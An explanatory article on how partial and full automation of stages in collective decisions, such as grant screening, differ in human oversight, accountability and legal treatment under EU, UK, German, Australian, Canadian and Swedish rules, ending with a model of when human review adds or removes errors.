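# Human oversight of automated steps in collective decisions: how partial and full automation differ in their consequences

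## Collective decisions, their stages and the role of people

A collective decision is one that several people make together or that an institution makes in a group's name. Jury verdicts and referendums are examples of the first kind. A benefits office's refusal of a claim is an example of the second, because it counts as the office's act even if a single official or program produced it. The two kinds often overlap, as when a foundation's committee votes and the foundation issues the decision in its own name.

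Software now does part of the work in both kinds of decision. It counts ballots, sorts claims, matches reviewers to proposals and pays out money. Human oversight is whatever lets a person notice what the software has done and change it. How much is lost when that person is removed depends a good deal on which part of the process the software handles.

### A grants committee and its stages

A committee of five that awards research grants for a foundation, for example, works in six stages, each a step in the process that leads to a decision. The office receives applications, and someone screens them for eligibility and obvious weakness. The members score the remaining applications individually, meet to discuss the scores, and then vote. Finally, the foundation pays the winners. An application that drops out at one stage never reaches the people who work at the later ones.

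Real funders work in much the same way. The "la Caixa" Foundation, a large Spanish charity, runs a biomedical programme that receives 500 to 700 applications a year. *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* (Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues, 2024) describes the programme's three main stages: an eligibility screen, remote review by outside experts, and interviews with about 80 finalists. The interviews can change the ranking considerably. In the 2020 round, a proposal's rank moved by an average of almost four places out of twelve between the remote review and the interview panel.

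The volume of applications gives funders a clear reason to use software. According to Times Higher Education's *Research funders 'flooded with AI-assisted applications'* (2026), the Research on Research Institute found that applications to 12 funders rose by an average of 57 per cent between 2022 and 2025. Funders have automated different stages. The "la Caixa" Foundation has used software for screening. The Swiss National Science Foundation, according to Technopolis Group, has used machine learning to match reviewers to proposals and to analyse their reports, but not to decide on merit.

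### Full and partial automation

A stage is fully automated when its output takes effect, or passes to the next stage, without a person judging it. It is partially automated when software produces or recommends an output and a person can change it before it takes effect. If the person replaces the output with a different one, that is an override. (The law has its own tests of full automation, which do not always draw the line in the same place.)

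The terms "partial automation" and "full automation" describe individual stages of a decision, and they mislead when applied to the whole process. Suppose the committee receives 300 applications, software rejects 100 of them at screening, and nobody looks at those 100. The five members then carefully score, discuss and vote on the other 200. They can truthfully say that they debated every application they saw, but the 100 rejected applicants still received a fully automated decision.

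Software can also run alongside a decision process without being a stage in it. Stanford Impact Labs' *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* describes a trial in which a university funder built an AI ranking tool during its 2025–2026 cycle and compared the tool's rankings with the choices it was making in its usual way. The tool cost about $200 to run, compared with roughly $3,000 for the standard process. A bad ranking in such a trial harms nobody because the rankings don't affect the decisions. Once staff begin to shortlist from the rankings, the tool becomes part of the decision, even if its error rate stays the same.

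The "la Caixa" screen gives some idea of how much a person can change at a single stage. According to Briefly's *When AI rejects your grant proposal*, a digest of press coverage, the software flagged 122 of 714 applications in one recent call as having a low chance of success. Two human reviewers reinstated 46 of them and rejected the other 76. Without the reviewers, the same software would have rejected all 122. The "la Caixa" Foundation's *Results of the Call* also reports 76 removals, with 638 proposals going on to expert evaluation.

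So people overturned more than a third of the flags. It is harder to judge how much the overrides were worth. Of the 638 proposals that went to review, 34 (5.3 per cent) won a grant. At that rate, two or three of the 46 proposals whose flags were overturned would have won, but the real number may well be lower because the software had picked them out as weak. All 46 applicants did get a reading by specialists, which they would not have had under a fully automated screen.

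Even careful reporting can blur the difference between flagging an application and rejecting it. Science|Business, a news service on research policy, wrote that the foundation's model screened out around one in six applications, with two people checking. That figure fits the share that the software flagged, but the foundation removed about one in nine.

Carbonell Cortés and colleagues point out that the foundation needs human oversight only where the algorithm flags a proposal for removal, since all other proposals continue to peer review. Under the definitions above, the screen is therefore partially automated for the proposals it flags and fully automated for those it lets through. This is a reasonable use of reviewers' time, because experts will still assess a weak proposal that the screen misses, but no later stage can restore a strong one that it wrongly removes. Technopolis Group cites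 evidence of this risk from a national funding programme in India, where automated screening could exclude promising proposals before any expert saw them.

### In, on, over and out of the loop

The usual terms for a person's position relative to software refer to a loop, and the positions differ in what the person can stop.

A person in the loop must approve each output before it takes effect. If the screening officer does not sign, no rejection goes out, so the officer can stop any individual error they recognise. They may miss errors, however, because people tend to follow automated outputs without checking them (automation bias). Requiring approval also causes delays, for example when the officer is ill and cases accumulate.

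When a person is on the loop, as a monitor, the default is the opposite, and outputs take effect unless the monitor steps in. The monitor can therefore stop only the errors they notice in time. If they do not respond, for whatever reason, the output is treated as approved.

Someone over the loop sets the rules and reviews overall performance, without seeing individual outputs as they occur. A board member might learn in December that the software had rejected applications from small universities at twice the rate of those from large ones. The board member could have the threshold changed for the next round, but this year's applicants would already have received their decision letters. A person out of the loop cannot stop any decision and is likely to learn of a problem only when someone complains.

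These positions can look interchangeable in a policy document. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues interpret the human oversight requirement in the European Commission's 2019 ethics guidelines for AI as monitoring "either in an overall manner or at every individual instance". A funder may count both as oversight, but only monitoring every instance helps an applicant whom the software has wrongly rejected, unless somebody reopens the case.

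### Four functions and ten levels

The loop positions describe the person's role, and a framework from engineering psychology adds a more detailed description of the software's share of the work. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed it in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* as a basis for deciding which functions of a system to automate and how far, reasoning that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. They separate four functions, each of which can have its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and acting on it.

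A single stage can contain all four functions. At screening, software might collect the forms and look up each applicant's publications (acquiring), estimate the chance that reviewers will like the project (analysing), pick the applications to turn down (selecting) and send the letters (acting). A committee could automate the first two functions completely and keep the third for its members. This is mostly cautious, but if the software drops an attachment while collecting the files, the member who makes the choice has full authority over it and no way of knowing that something is missing.

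More recent writing about AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by operating other software, makes similar distinctions. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, separate prediction, recommendation, decision and execution, so that permission for one does not carry over to the next.

The levels of automation run from 1, where a person does everything, to 10, where the software does everything. *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard, lists the same ten levels. The table applies them to the screening of one application, which can be passed, rejected, returned for correction or referred to another programme.

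| Level | What the software does | At the screening stage | Where the person stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Acts without human intervention | Rejects the application and notifies no member | Out of the loop |
| 9 | Acts, and informs a person only if its own criteria call for it | Rejects, and reports only the cases its settings pick out | Out of the loop |
| 8 | Acts, and informs a person on request | Rejects; a member who asks can see the list | Out of the loop |
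| 7 | Acts, then informs a person | Rejects, then sends the committee a notice | Out of the loop, but able to try to undo the result |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Rejects on Friday unless a member objects | On the loop |
| 5 | Acts once a person approves | Rejects after a member approves | In the loop |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Recommends rejection; a member decides and acts | In the loop, and makes the choice |
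| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Leaves "reject" and "return for correction" | In the loop, and makes the choice |
| 2 | Offers all the options | Lists the four possible outcomes | In the loop, and makes the choice |
| 1 | Offers no assistance | A member reads the file and decides | No automation |

From level 7 upwards a person may still stand over the loop, if someone reviews the rejection rates and can change the rules.

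Level 6 is nominally partial automation, because a member can change the output before Friday. A person has judged the application if the member opens the file and leaves the rejection in place, but if Friday passes while the member is travelling, nobody has judged it and the applicant is treated just as at level 7. A committee working at level 6 therefore uses a mixture of partial and full automation, and the proportions can be known only from a record of which files the members opened. The FAA's advice on monitoring gives some reason to expect lapses. It recommends that nobody do a purely monitoring task for more than 20 minutes at a time, because attention has slipped within that time in laboratory studies.

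The FAA advises designers to go no higher than level 4, where the system suggests an option, for tasks with greater uncertainty and risk. It allows high levels where both are low. This advice was meant for aviation systems, so it applies to committees only by analogy, but the analogy works well enough. The same screening stage can include tasks with very different levels of uncertainty. Checking whether a budget exceeds the programme's cap involves almost none, and level 10 seems fine for it. Judging which of two good cancer projects is better involves a great deal of uncertainty, as the shifting ranks at "la Caixa" suggest.

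The framework has critics within human-factors research. In an exchange with David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with him that models of this type may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that their predictions often fail in practice. This objection has little bearing on the scale's use as a record of who is allowed to do what, but it means that a level is not a reliable guide to how well people working at that level will perform.

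### Accountability, cause and blame

Who could have stopped an error and who must answer for it are separate questions. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, must explain and justify its conduct. The forum, such as a court, an auditor, a parliament or a superior, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. For the grants committee, the obvious forum is the foundation's board.

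Bovens deliberately includes the possibility of consequences, because without it the actor is only supplying information. The consequences need not be formal penalties. A forum can block or amend a decision, and sometimes public questioning is enough of a consequence. Transparency alone is not accountability under this definition, because the foundation could publish all the code of its screening software and still not be obliged to answer anyone's questions. Control also differs from accountability, because it includes steering conduct in advance. A member who can veto a rejection has control over the software, but is accountable only if someone can later ask why they did or did not use the veto.

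Being accountable for an outcome differs from causing it or being blamed for it. If a clerk enters the wrong closing date and the software rejects an application that arrived on time, the clerk's error and the program have together caused the rejection. The foundation's director has to explain it to the board. The applicant, who knows neither the clerk nor the director, blames the five members whose names are on the website, although they never saw the file. Unlike blame, accountability requires a forum and gives the actor a chance to explain. It can end in approval, and Bovens remarks that forums often judge actors favourably.

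Even without software, a forum may struggle to find the right actor, because so many people handle a policy before it takes effect. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands and describes four ways for a forum to deal with it. It can hold the organisation itself to account, which fits the second sense of collective decision and avoids the need to identify individuals. It can start with the person at the top and leave them to deal with their subordinates. It can make any member answer for the whole body, which Bovens thinks is hard to justify morally except in special cases such as small collegiate bodies, which might include a committee of five. Or it can judge each person by what they contributed, which he regards as the fairest way to decide sanctions.

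The last of these suffers most when a stage becomes fully automated. While a member still reads the rejected files, the board can ask them why a particular application failed. Once nobody reads the files, the only people who contributed to the rejection are those who earlier chose the software, set its threshold and decided that no one needed to look. They may be hard to reach. Bovens observed that members of ordinary committees often leave before it becomes obvious that their rules did not work very well, and a threshold can likewise stay in use long after the person who set it has left.

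## Where the law separates full from partial automation

Legislators and judges have chosen different tests for when a decision counts as made by software. In European Union data protection law, the answer depends on whether a person was really involved, and in German administrative law, on whether the rule leaves room for judgement. An Australian court looked for a human mental process, while Canada's federal government goes by the impact of the decision. The same rejection letter can therefore be classified differently under these tests, and different duties follow.

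### Whether a person was really involved

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing someone a loan clearly qualifies. Refusing a research grant is a less clear case, but an applicant whose salary depends on the grant would have a good argument. Only individuals have this right, so a university applying in its own name would not.

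The EU Court of Justice treats this right as a prohibition, so it applies even if nobody invokes it. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. When the organisation relies on a contract or on consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the outcome. It must also give them meaningful information about the logic behind the decision. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025) the Court held that handing over a formula does not satisfy this duty, because the person needs an intelligible account of how the organisation used their data to reach the result.

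If a person was properly involved in the decision, Article 22 does not apply. The organisation must still handle data fairly and accurately under the rest of the GDPR, but the applicant loses the specific right to demand that a human look at the case. If "solely" is read literally, one click by one employee would be enough to take the decision outside the prohibition.

Europe's data protection authorities rejected that reading in joint guidelines finalised in 2018. An organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and oversight must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Oversight therefore falls short if a screening officer with the authority to reinstate applicants confirms 100 rejections from a list of reference numbers without considering the data, or if a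 junior assistant reads every file but cannot reinstate anyone.

This test divides cases differently from the loop positions and the levels of automation. At level 6 the members have every power that the guidelines require, but if none of them opens the file before the time for a veto runs out, the rejection still seems to be solely automated.

The Court extended Article 22 in another direction with its SCHUFA judgment (C-634/21) of December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates the probability that a person will repay and gives lenders the score. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had scored her. The agency outlined its method but refused to disclose the weights it used, and argued that the lenders made the decisions. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or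 end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases.

The reasoning was practical. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could ask only the lender for an explanation, and the lender generally did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA knew but would have had no duty to explain it. Treating the score as the decision gives SCHUFA that duty.

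Under the judgment, a committee that buys a quality score from an outside supplier may believe it is only taking advice when in law the supplier has already made the decision. However, the Court did not define "draws strongly", and it left unclear how the rule applies when a score is followed in fewer than "almost all cases". At the "la Caixa" Foundation, where reviewers overturned more than a third of the flags, it would be difficult to argue that the flag determined the decision. The argument would be much easier if they had upheld 98 per cent, although a high rate of agreement could also mean that the software was usually right.

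### The United Kingdom's version of the test

The UK inherited Article 22 when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces it with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR. Under these articles, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling (the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics).

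The regulators' interpretation of "solely" is therefore now part of the statute, but Parliament has also made less depend on it. In most cases, an organisation may now make significant decisions by software alone, provided that it tells the person and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter restrictions remain for sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity. Computer Weekly's *Regulating automated decision making in the Data Use and Access Bill*, written before the bill became law, called this a material relaxation. In the case of the grants committee, the law now permits full automation of the screening stage more readily and relies on a person to intervene afterwards if the applicant asks.

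Ministers can also make regulations that specify what counts as meaningful involvement, and Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wants them to do so. The committee's *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) lists the limits of human oversight among the weaknesses of existing protection, and warns that people often don't know that AI is being used in a way that affects them. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, quotes the committee as saying, "The mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough". In his summary, the committee argues that the reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view that is not simply shaped by the system's output.

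This requires more than the 2018 guidelines do. An experienced officer with full authority could read the whole file and satisfy the guidelines, but still have formed a view of the proposal from the score at the top of the page. To be independent in the committee's sense, the officer might have to read the proposal before seeing the score. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds a condition from engineering that the reviewer must have permission and practical power to act on their own judgement in the time available.

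The second half of the committee's recommendation is that people should receive enough information to challenge an automated decision effectively, according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. Not everyone who gave evidence thought new legislation was necessary. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, told the committee that it did not consider AI's challenges to privacy and data protection "insurmountable under the current legislation". The recommendations have no legal force, and Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the government made no commitments by its deadline for responding.

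### The proposed change to Article 22

The EU may also loosen its rule. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 as a list of circumstances in which solely automated decisions are allowed. The three grounds would stay the same, but an organisation could rely on the contract ground even if a human could have made the same decision. This would end the current argument that automation isn't "necessary" for a contract when an employee could make the decision.

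The EU has not adopted this change, so the existing Article 22 still applies, together with the guidelines and the SCHUFA judgment. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that the member states had agreed on a negotiating position on the wider package. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that negotiations will begin once the European Parliament has agreed on its own position.

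### Whether the rule leaves room for judgement

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, sets two conditions for fully automating administrative acts, which are the binding individual decisions of public authorities. A legal provision must permit the automation, and the authority must have neither discretion nor a margin of assessment.

German law distinguishes discretion from a margin of assessment. An authority has discretion when the facts are settled and it may still choose between several lawful outcomes, such as whether to waive a fee. It has a margin of assessment when it must apply a standard on which the courts largely defer to its judgement, as they do with the marking of examinations. A funder has neither when it decides whether an application arrived by the closing date. Deciding whether a project is "of high scientific quality" probably involves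 a margin of assessment, and choosing between two projects that both meet the standard may well involve discretion.

The content of the rule therefore matters more here than the quality of the human review. Software may calculate an entitlement and send the letter if the legislature has permitted it, but it may not decide alone where judgement is necessary, however accurate it is. If an authority exceeds these limits, its act is unlawful, but under German law an unlawful act usually remains effective until the authority withdraws it or a court annuls it, so the recipient still has to object.

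German law also lets cases that the software was not built to handle leave the automated route. Under section 24 of the same Act, an authority that uses automatic means must take account of relevant facts that a person reports and that the automated procedure would have missed. Tax law goes further by letting taxpayers write in a designated field of the return that the case needs an official's attention, which takes the return out of the automated route. A grants office could do the same with a box marked "circumstances the form does not cover", provided that someone reads what applicants write in it.

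One difficulty is that authorities can rewrite a rule so that applying it requires no judgement. A funder might replace "promising early-career researcher" with "doctorate awarded within the last seven years and at least three publications", which software can apply without discretion. Staff then exercise judgement once, when they draft the criterion, instead of on each file. This makes the automation easier to defend in law, but leaves a researcher with two outstanding papers worse off than before.

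### Whether anyone reached a conclusion

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Full Court of Australia's Federal Court had to decide whether a letter from the tax office contained a decision. Mr Pintarich owed tax and interest. An officer entered details into a template for bulk letters, and the resulting letter said that the office would accept a lump sum of about A$839,000, which it described as including the interest. He paid. The tax office later claimed that he still owed interest, arguing that no official had decided to cancel it.

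Two of the three judges agreed with the tax office. They held that a decision generally requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion. The letter was the outward expression, but the officer had not considered whether the office should waive the interest, so there was no decision for the taxpayer to rely on.

Justice Kerr dissented. He thought that the legal idea of a decision had to change as technology changed how authorities reach decisions, and that people need to be able to rely on what government sends them. His argument seems stronger from the recipient's position, since someone who receives such a letter cannot know what was in an official's mind. The majority's view has some merit when a program sends out an obvious mistake, because an authority bound by every letter its software generated could lose a lot of money to a typing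 error.

Under the GDPR, the absence of a person's judgement gives the affected individual extra rights, whereas in *Pintarich* it meant there was no decision for the individual to rely on. It could also stop a disappointed applicant from using one of the main routes to judicial review in Australia, which is for "decisions". Parliament can prevent this by statute. The Migration Act, for instance, lets the immigration minister arrange for computer programs to make certain decisions and treats the results as the minister's own.

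### How serious the decision is

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to federal departments and covers any technology that "either assists or replaces" the judgement of a human decision-maker. It therefore includes partial automation, and adding a human reviewer does not exempt a department.

Before using a system, the department completes a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places the system at one of four levels. At Level I, the effects on people's rights, health or economic interests are small, brief and reversible. At Level II, they are moderate and probably reversible. At Level III, they are high and hard to reverse, and at Level IV, they are very high and irreversible. Systems at Levels I and II may decide without direct human involvement. At Levels III and IV, people must intervene at specific points, and "the final decision must be made by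 a human", as quoted by the European Corporate Governance Institute (ECGI) in a discussion of such laws.

Linking oversight to harm makes sense, because people then spend their time on the cases where an error would do the most harm. But the level applies to the whole system, not to each case. If a grants programme is at Level II because most unsuccessful applicants can try again next year, a researcher whose residence permit expires in March gets the same oversight as everyone else. The department also answers the questionnaire itself, which gives it some reason to choose the milder answer, though it has to publish the result. Because the directive is an internal government instrument, not an Act of Parliament, it gives applicants no right comparable to Article 22.

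### What a committee may delegate

When the decision-maker is a group, a further legal question is whether the group may delegate its power to a program at all. This question arose in Sweden's municipalities, where committees of politicians make many of the decisions about individual residents. Under the Local Government Act, a committee could delegate a decision to a subcommittee, a single member or an employee, and a program is none of these. Sweden's general Administrative Procedure Act had recognised since 2018 that an authority can reach a decision automatically, but that did not settle whether a municipal committee could delegate its power to a program.

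An amendment in force since July 2022 allows committees to use automated decisions. The ordinary limits on delegation show which decisions the members are expected to make themselves. These include decisions about the goals and direction of the committee's work, and decisions affecting individuals that raise questions of principle or are otherwise of major importance.

This way of drawing the line is attractive for a grants committee because it starts from what the members are there to do. They could leave late applications to software and review the first application from a discipline the programme has never funded themselves. But somebody has to recognise such an application when it arrives. If software separates the routine cases from the important ones, that sorting is a fully automated stage, and the members will never hear of an important case misclassified as routine.

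### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

The EU's AI Act regulates the system more than the individual decision. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These include some systems used in recruitment, education, credit scoring and public benefits. Research grants are not listed, although a fellowship that comes with a job might fall under recruitment.

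The purpose, as the Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) quotes it, is "to prevent or minimise the risks to health, safety or fundamental rights". The overseers must be in a position to do several things, so far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
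- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop it safely.

Organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties do not require a person to approve each output. A monitor on the loop could satisfy Article 14 if they were really able to step in. A system can therefore comply with the AI Act and still produce solely automated decisions under the GDPR, and an organisation may have to obey both laws.

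Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, in which software identifies a person, usually from a camera image, by comparing them with a database. The organisation may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. For law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, EU or national law can lift this requirement where it considers two checks disproportionate. The Act's explanatory recitals allow the system's operator to be one of the two people, and accept entries in the system's log as a sufficient record of their checks. Two people who look at the same match on the same screen may make the same mistake, so much depends on how independent the organisation makes the two checks.

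These duties do not yet apply. The EU has postponed their start, which was set for August 2026 for the main group of high-risk systems. iubenda's *Parliament adopts the AI Omnibus* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed areas of use, such as recruitment and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. The European Parliament approved the change by 423 votes to 57 on 16 June 2026, and the Council adopted it on 29 June, according to Digital Policy Alert. This law is separate from the pending package that would amend Article 22.

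### One screening stage under three tests

The table illustrates the disagreements by comparing four ways of running the grants committee's screen under the tests of involvement, discretion and impact. In this example, the committee belongs to a public authority subject to all these laws, and a rejection significantly affects the individual researcher.

| How the screen works | Involvement (GDPR) | Discretion (Germany) | Impact (Canada) |
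|---|---|---|---|
| Software rejects late applications and nobody looks | Solely automated; needs one of the three grounds | Allowed if a legal provision permits it | Allowed at Levels I and II |
| Software rejects weak proposals and nobody looks | Solely automated; needs one of the three grounds | Not allowed | Allowed at Levels I and II |
| Software recommends rejection and an officer signs the list unread | Still solely automated | Outside section 35a on its wording, but open to challenge | Allowed at Levels I and II; doubtful above |
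| An officer reads each file and can reinstate it | Article 22 does not apply | Outside section 35a | Can satisfy the human-decision rule at every level |

The GDPR does not distinguish between a late application and a weak one. That seems reasonable even for a comparison of two dates, because a rule without any discretion still produces a wrong result from a wrong input, such as the closing date the clerk entered incorrectly, and the researcher loses just as much. The German test distinguishes sharply between the two cases, but gives less help to someone harmed by a bad input, apart from the duty to consider facts that they report.

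The tests disagree most about weak proposals. Under the GDPR, a funder might justify the automated screen if it has the applicants' explicit consent and the required safeguards, though consent means little when applicants must give it to be considered for a grant. In Germany consent makes no difference, because the decision involves judgement. In Canada the result depends on how the department rates the loss of a grant. If applicants can try again in a year, Level II is plausible and no person has to be involved.

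The laws also differ when the officer signs the rejection without reading it. Under the GDPR, the decision still counts as fully automated. Section 35a covers only acts issued entirely by automatic means, so on its wording the signature may be enough to exclude the rejection. The applicant would then have to argue that the authority never exercised the judgement the law gave it, which German courts accept as a reason to annul a decision. The Australian majority might have found that no decision had been made.

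### Whether such rules reward a signature

If human involvement exempts a decision from a restriction, an organisation has a reason to provide the cheapest involvement that qualifies. An officer would need about eight minutes to review the committee's 100 rejected applications at five seconds each, and more than 33 hours at twenty minutes each. Few funders would pay for the longer review if both counted as human decisions.

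Applicants could be worse off when an officer signs off on automated results without reading the applications than when the funder is open about the automation. A funder that admitted its screen was fully automated, and relied on consent, would have to let applicants obtain human intervention and contest the result. A funder with a signing officer would claim that Article 22 did not apply, leaving applicants with no human reader and no right to ask for one. A witness before a Canadian parliamentary committee said that people often rubber-stamp outputs after looking at them for three to five seconds, to evade legal rules (testimony recorded on openparliament.ca). The witness called this "quasi-automation". The testimony does not establish how common it is.

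Green makes the complaint more generally in a 2022 review of 41 policies that prescribe human oversight. As Crick summarises it, Green argues that these policies often assign people tasks that the evidence suggests they cannot perform reliably, and so may give false reassurance about flawed systems. If Green is right, even an honest reviewer may provide less protection than the law assumes.

Regulators answer the charge of nominal review by saying that a signature of this kind does not count as human involvement, and on the law they are right. The 2018 guidelines exclude token involvement, and at least one court has applied the idea. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal treated Uber's deactivation of the accounts of drivers it suspected of fraud as automated decisions, after finding that Uber's staff had contributed little more than a symbolic act.

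Regulators have also tried to specify what real review requires. In its *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU institutions' own use of data, argues that common assumptions about how well people monitor such systems are too optimistic. Its recommendations include training and support for operators, explainable outputs, a clear interface, and operators with the right expertise and intentions. The Dutch authority based its consultation document on court decisions, scientific literature and its own staff's experience, and discussed it with its counterparts elsewhere in Europe.

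The reply is weaker on enforcement. The rejected researcher sees a letter with a name at the bottom and cannot tell whether the officer spent five seconds or twenty minutes on the file. The funder has that information, if anyone does. Most of the criteria also describe what a reviewer has, such as authority, training or a good interface, and an officer can have all of these and still sign whatever appears on the screen. For example, Washington State's law on facial recognition requires "meaningful human review", which ECGI describes as essentially review by someone with the authority to alter the decision. A reviewer can have that authority for years without using it.

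*Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* argues that both EU laws neglect the quality of oversight and that organisations should assess continuously and rigorously whether it works. The grants committee could improve its reply considerably by recording how long officers spend on each file, how often they reinstate an applicant and what happens to the proposals they reinstate. A low reinstatement rate would prove nothing by itself, but it would be difficult to explain to a regulator why officers had spent only a few seconds on each file and reinstated no one in a year.

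The UK's approach weakens the incentive in a different way. A funder that may openly automate its screening has less reason to appoint a token officer, because it has fewer restrictions to avoid. But more applicants may receive a rejection that nobody has read, and they must then know that they can ask for a person to review it.

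## A person who reviews every automated output

Suppose the grants office pays an officer to read every application that the software proposes to reject, instead of having someone merely sign the rejections. Under most of the laws described above, the rejections then count as human decisions. But the review makes decisions more accurate only if the officer corrects more mistakes than they introduce, which reviewers do not always do.

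### One review, step by step

At a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners decide whether to send a social worker to investigate reports of possible child abuse or neglect. In August 2016, the county began showing screeners a risk score from 1 to 20. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined what the screeners did with the score.

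The screener has the caller's account, the county's records on the family (hundreds of items), and the score. The screener does not get an explanation of the score or see the values that went into it. If the score for the child's risk of being placed in care outside the home is 18 or higher, the case is labeled "mandatory screen-in", but the screener can still close it with a supervisor's approval.

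What reviewers see limits the errors they can find. A grants officer who sees only a score and a reference number cannot discover that the software overlooked two of the applicant's publications, but an officer who can open the application might, given enough time.

People who review every output often have little time for each one. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of two exam exercises with 41 answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the AI's typical weaknesses or concentrating on borderline grades. The workshops were meant to improve interface design, so they are better evidence of how the work feels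 than of how many errors people catch.

Disagreeing with the software usually takes more effort than agreeing. In Allegheny, a screener can follow a mandatory flag alone but needs a supervisor's approval to override it. *Human supervision and decision-support systems* (Barot, 2024), a literature review for the French data protection authority, adds that disagreeing can seem risky when responsibility would otherwise fall on the algorithm. Requiring approval may prevent some careless overrides, but it probably also discourages busy or unsure screeners from making good ones.

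Nobody can tell afterwards whether review worked unless the office keeps the right records, including the data the software used, the output the reviewer saw, the final decision and the reason for any override. De-Arteaga and colleagues could do their study only because the county still had the scores its screeners had seen. Even with complete records, the right answer is often unknown. The county learns what social workers found in the families it investigated, but much less about the others, and a foundation seldom learns whether a project it rejected would have succeeded.

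### How review can add errors

Let *e* be the share of the software's outputs that are wrong, *d* the share of those wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of right outputs that the reviewer spoils by replacing them with wrong ones. The error rate that remains after review is

*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The first term is the errors the reviewer misses, and the second is the errors the reviewer introduces. The table shows the results per 10,000 outputs for an officer who corrects half of the wrong outputs (*d* = 0.5) and spoils 2 per cent of the right ones (*f* = 0.02).

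| Error rate before review | Wrong outputs | Corrected | Spoiled | Wrong after review | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 500 | 180 | 680 | 6.8% |
| 5% | 500 | 250 | 190 | 440 | 4.4% |
| 2% | 200 | 100 | 196 | 296 | about 3% |
| 0.5% | 50 | 25 | 199 | 224 | about 2.2% |

The officer is equally skilled in every row, but review helps when *e* is 10 per cent and does harm when it is 2 per cent, because the lower rate leaves fewer errors to correct and more correct outputs to change wrongly. Review reduces errors overall only when *e* is greater than *f*/(*d* + *f*), which is about 3.8 per cent for this officer.

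If an organisation keeps the same review while its software improves, the review can therefore start to add more errors than it removes without anyone noticing. However good the software becomes, this officer will still wrongly change 2 per cent of its correct outputs, so the final error rate cannot fall below 2 per cent. In practice *d* may also fall, because better software probably makes its remaining mistakes on harder cases, and an officer who rarely sees an error has less reason to look for one. If *d* fell to 0.2, review would do harm whenever the software's error rate was below about 9 per cent.

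The office can still keep the officer once the software passes the threshold. It could allow overrides only on strong grounds, such as a factual mistake the officer can point to. If that cut *f* to 0.2 per cent and left *d* unchanged, review would help at any error rate above 0.4 per cent. The office could also send the officer only the cases where the software is least reliable. If those cases had a 15 per cent error rate, the officer in the table would reduce it to about 9 per cent.

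The formula also gives every error equal weight, though some errors often matter more than others. When an officer reviews only proposed rejections, as at the "la Caixa" Foundation, a spoiled output takes up some of the experts' time, while a correction may save a good project. At a 2 per cent error rate, the officer spoils about twice as many outputs as they correct, so review is still worthwhile if the benefit of a correction is more than twice the harm of a spoiled output.

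### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias lowers *d*, because reviewers who trust the output do not check it. Researchers divide the resulting mistakes into two kinds. In an omission error, the person fails to act because the software raised no alarm, as when an officer lets an unflagged fraudulent application through. In a commission error, the person acts on a wrong recommendation although other information contradicts it, as when an officer confirms the rejection of an eligible applicant.

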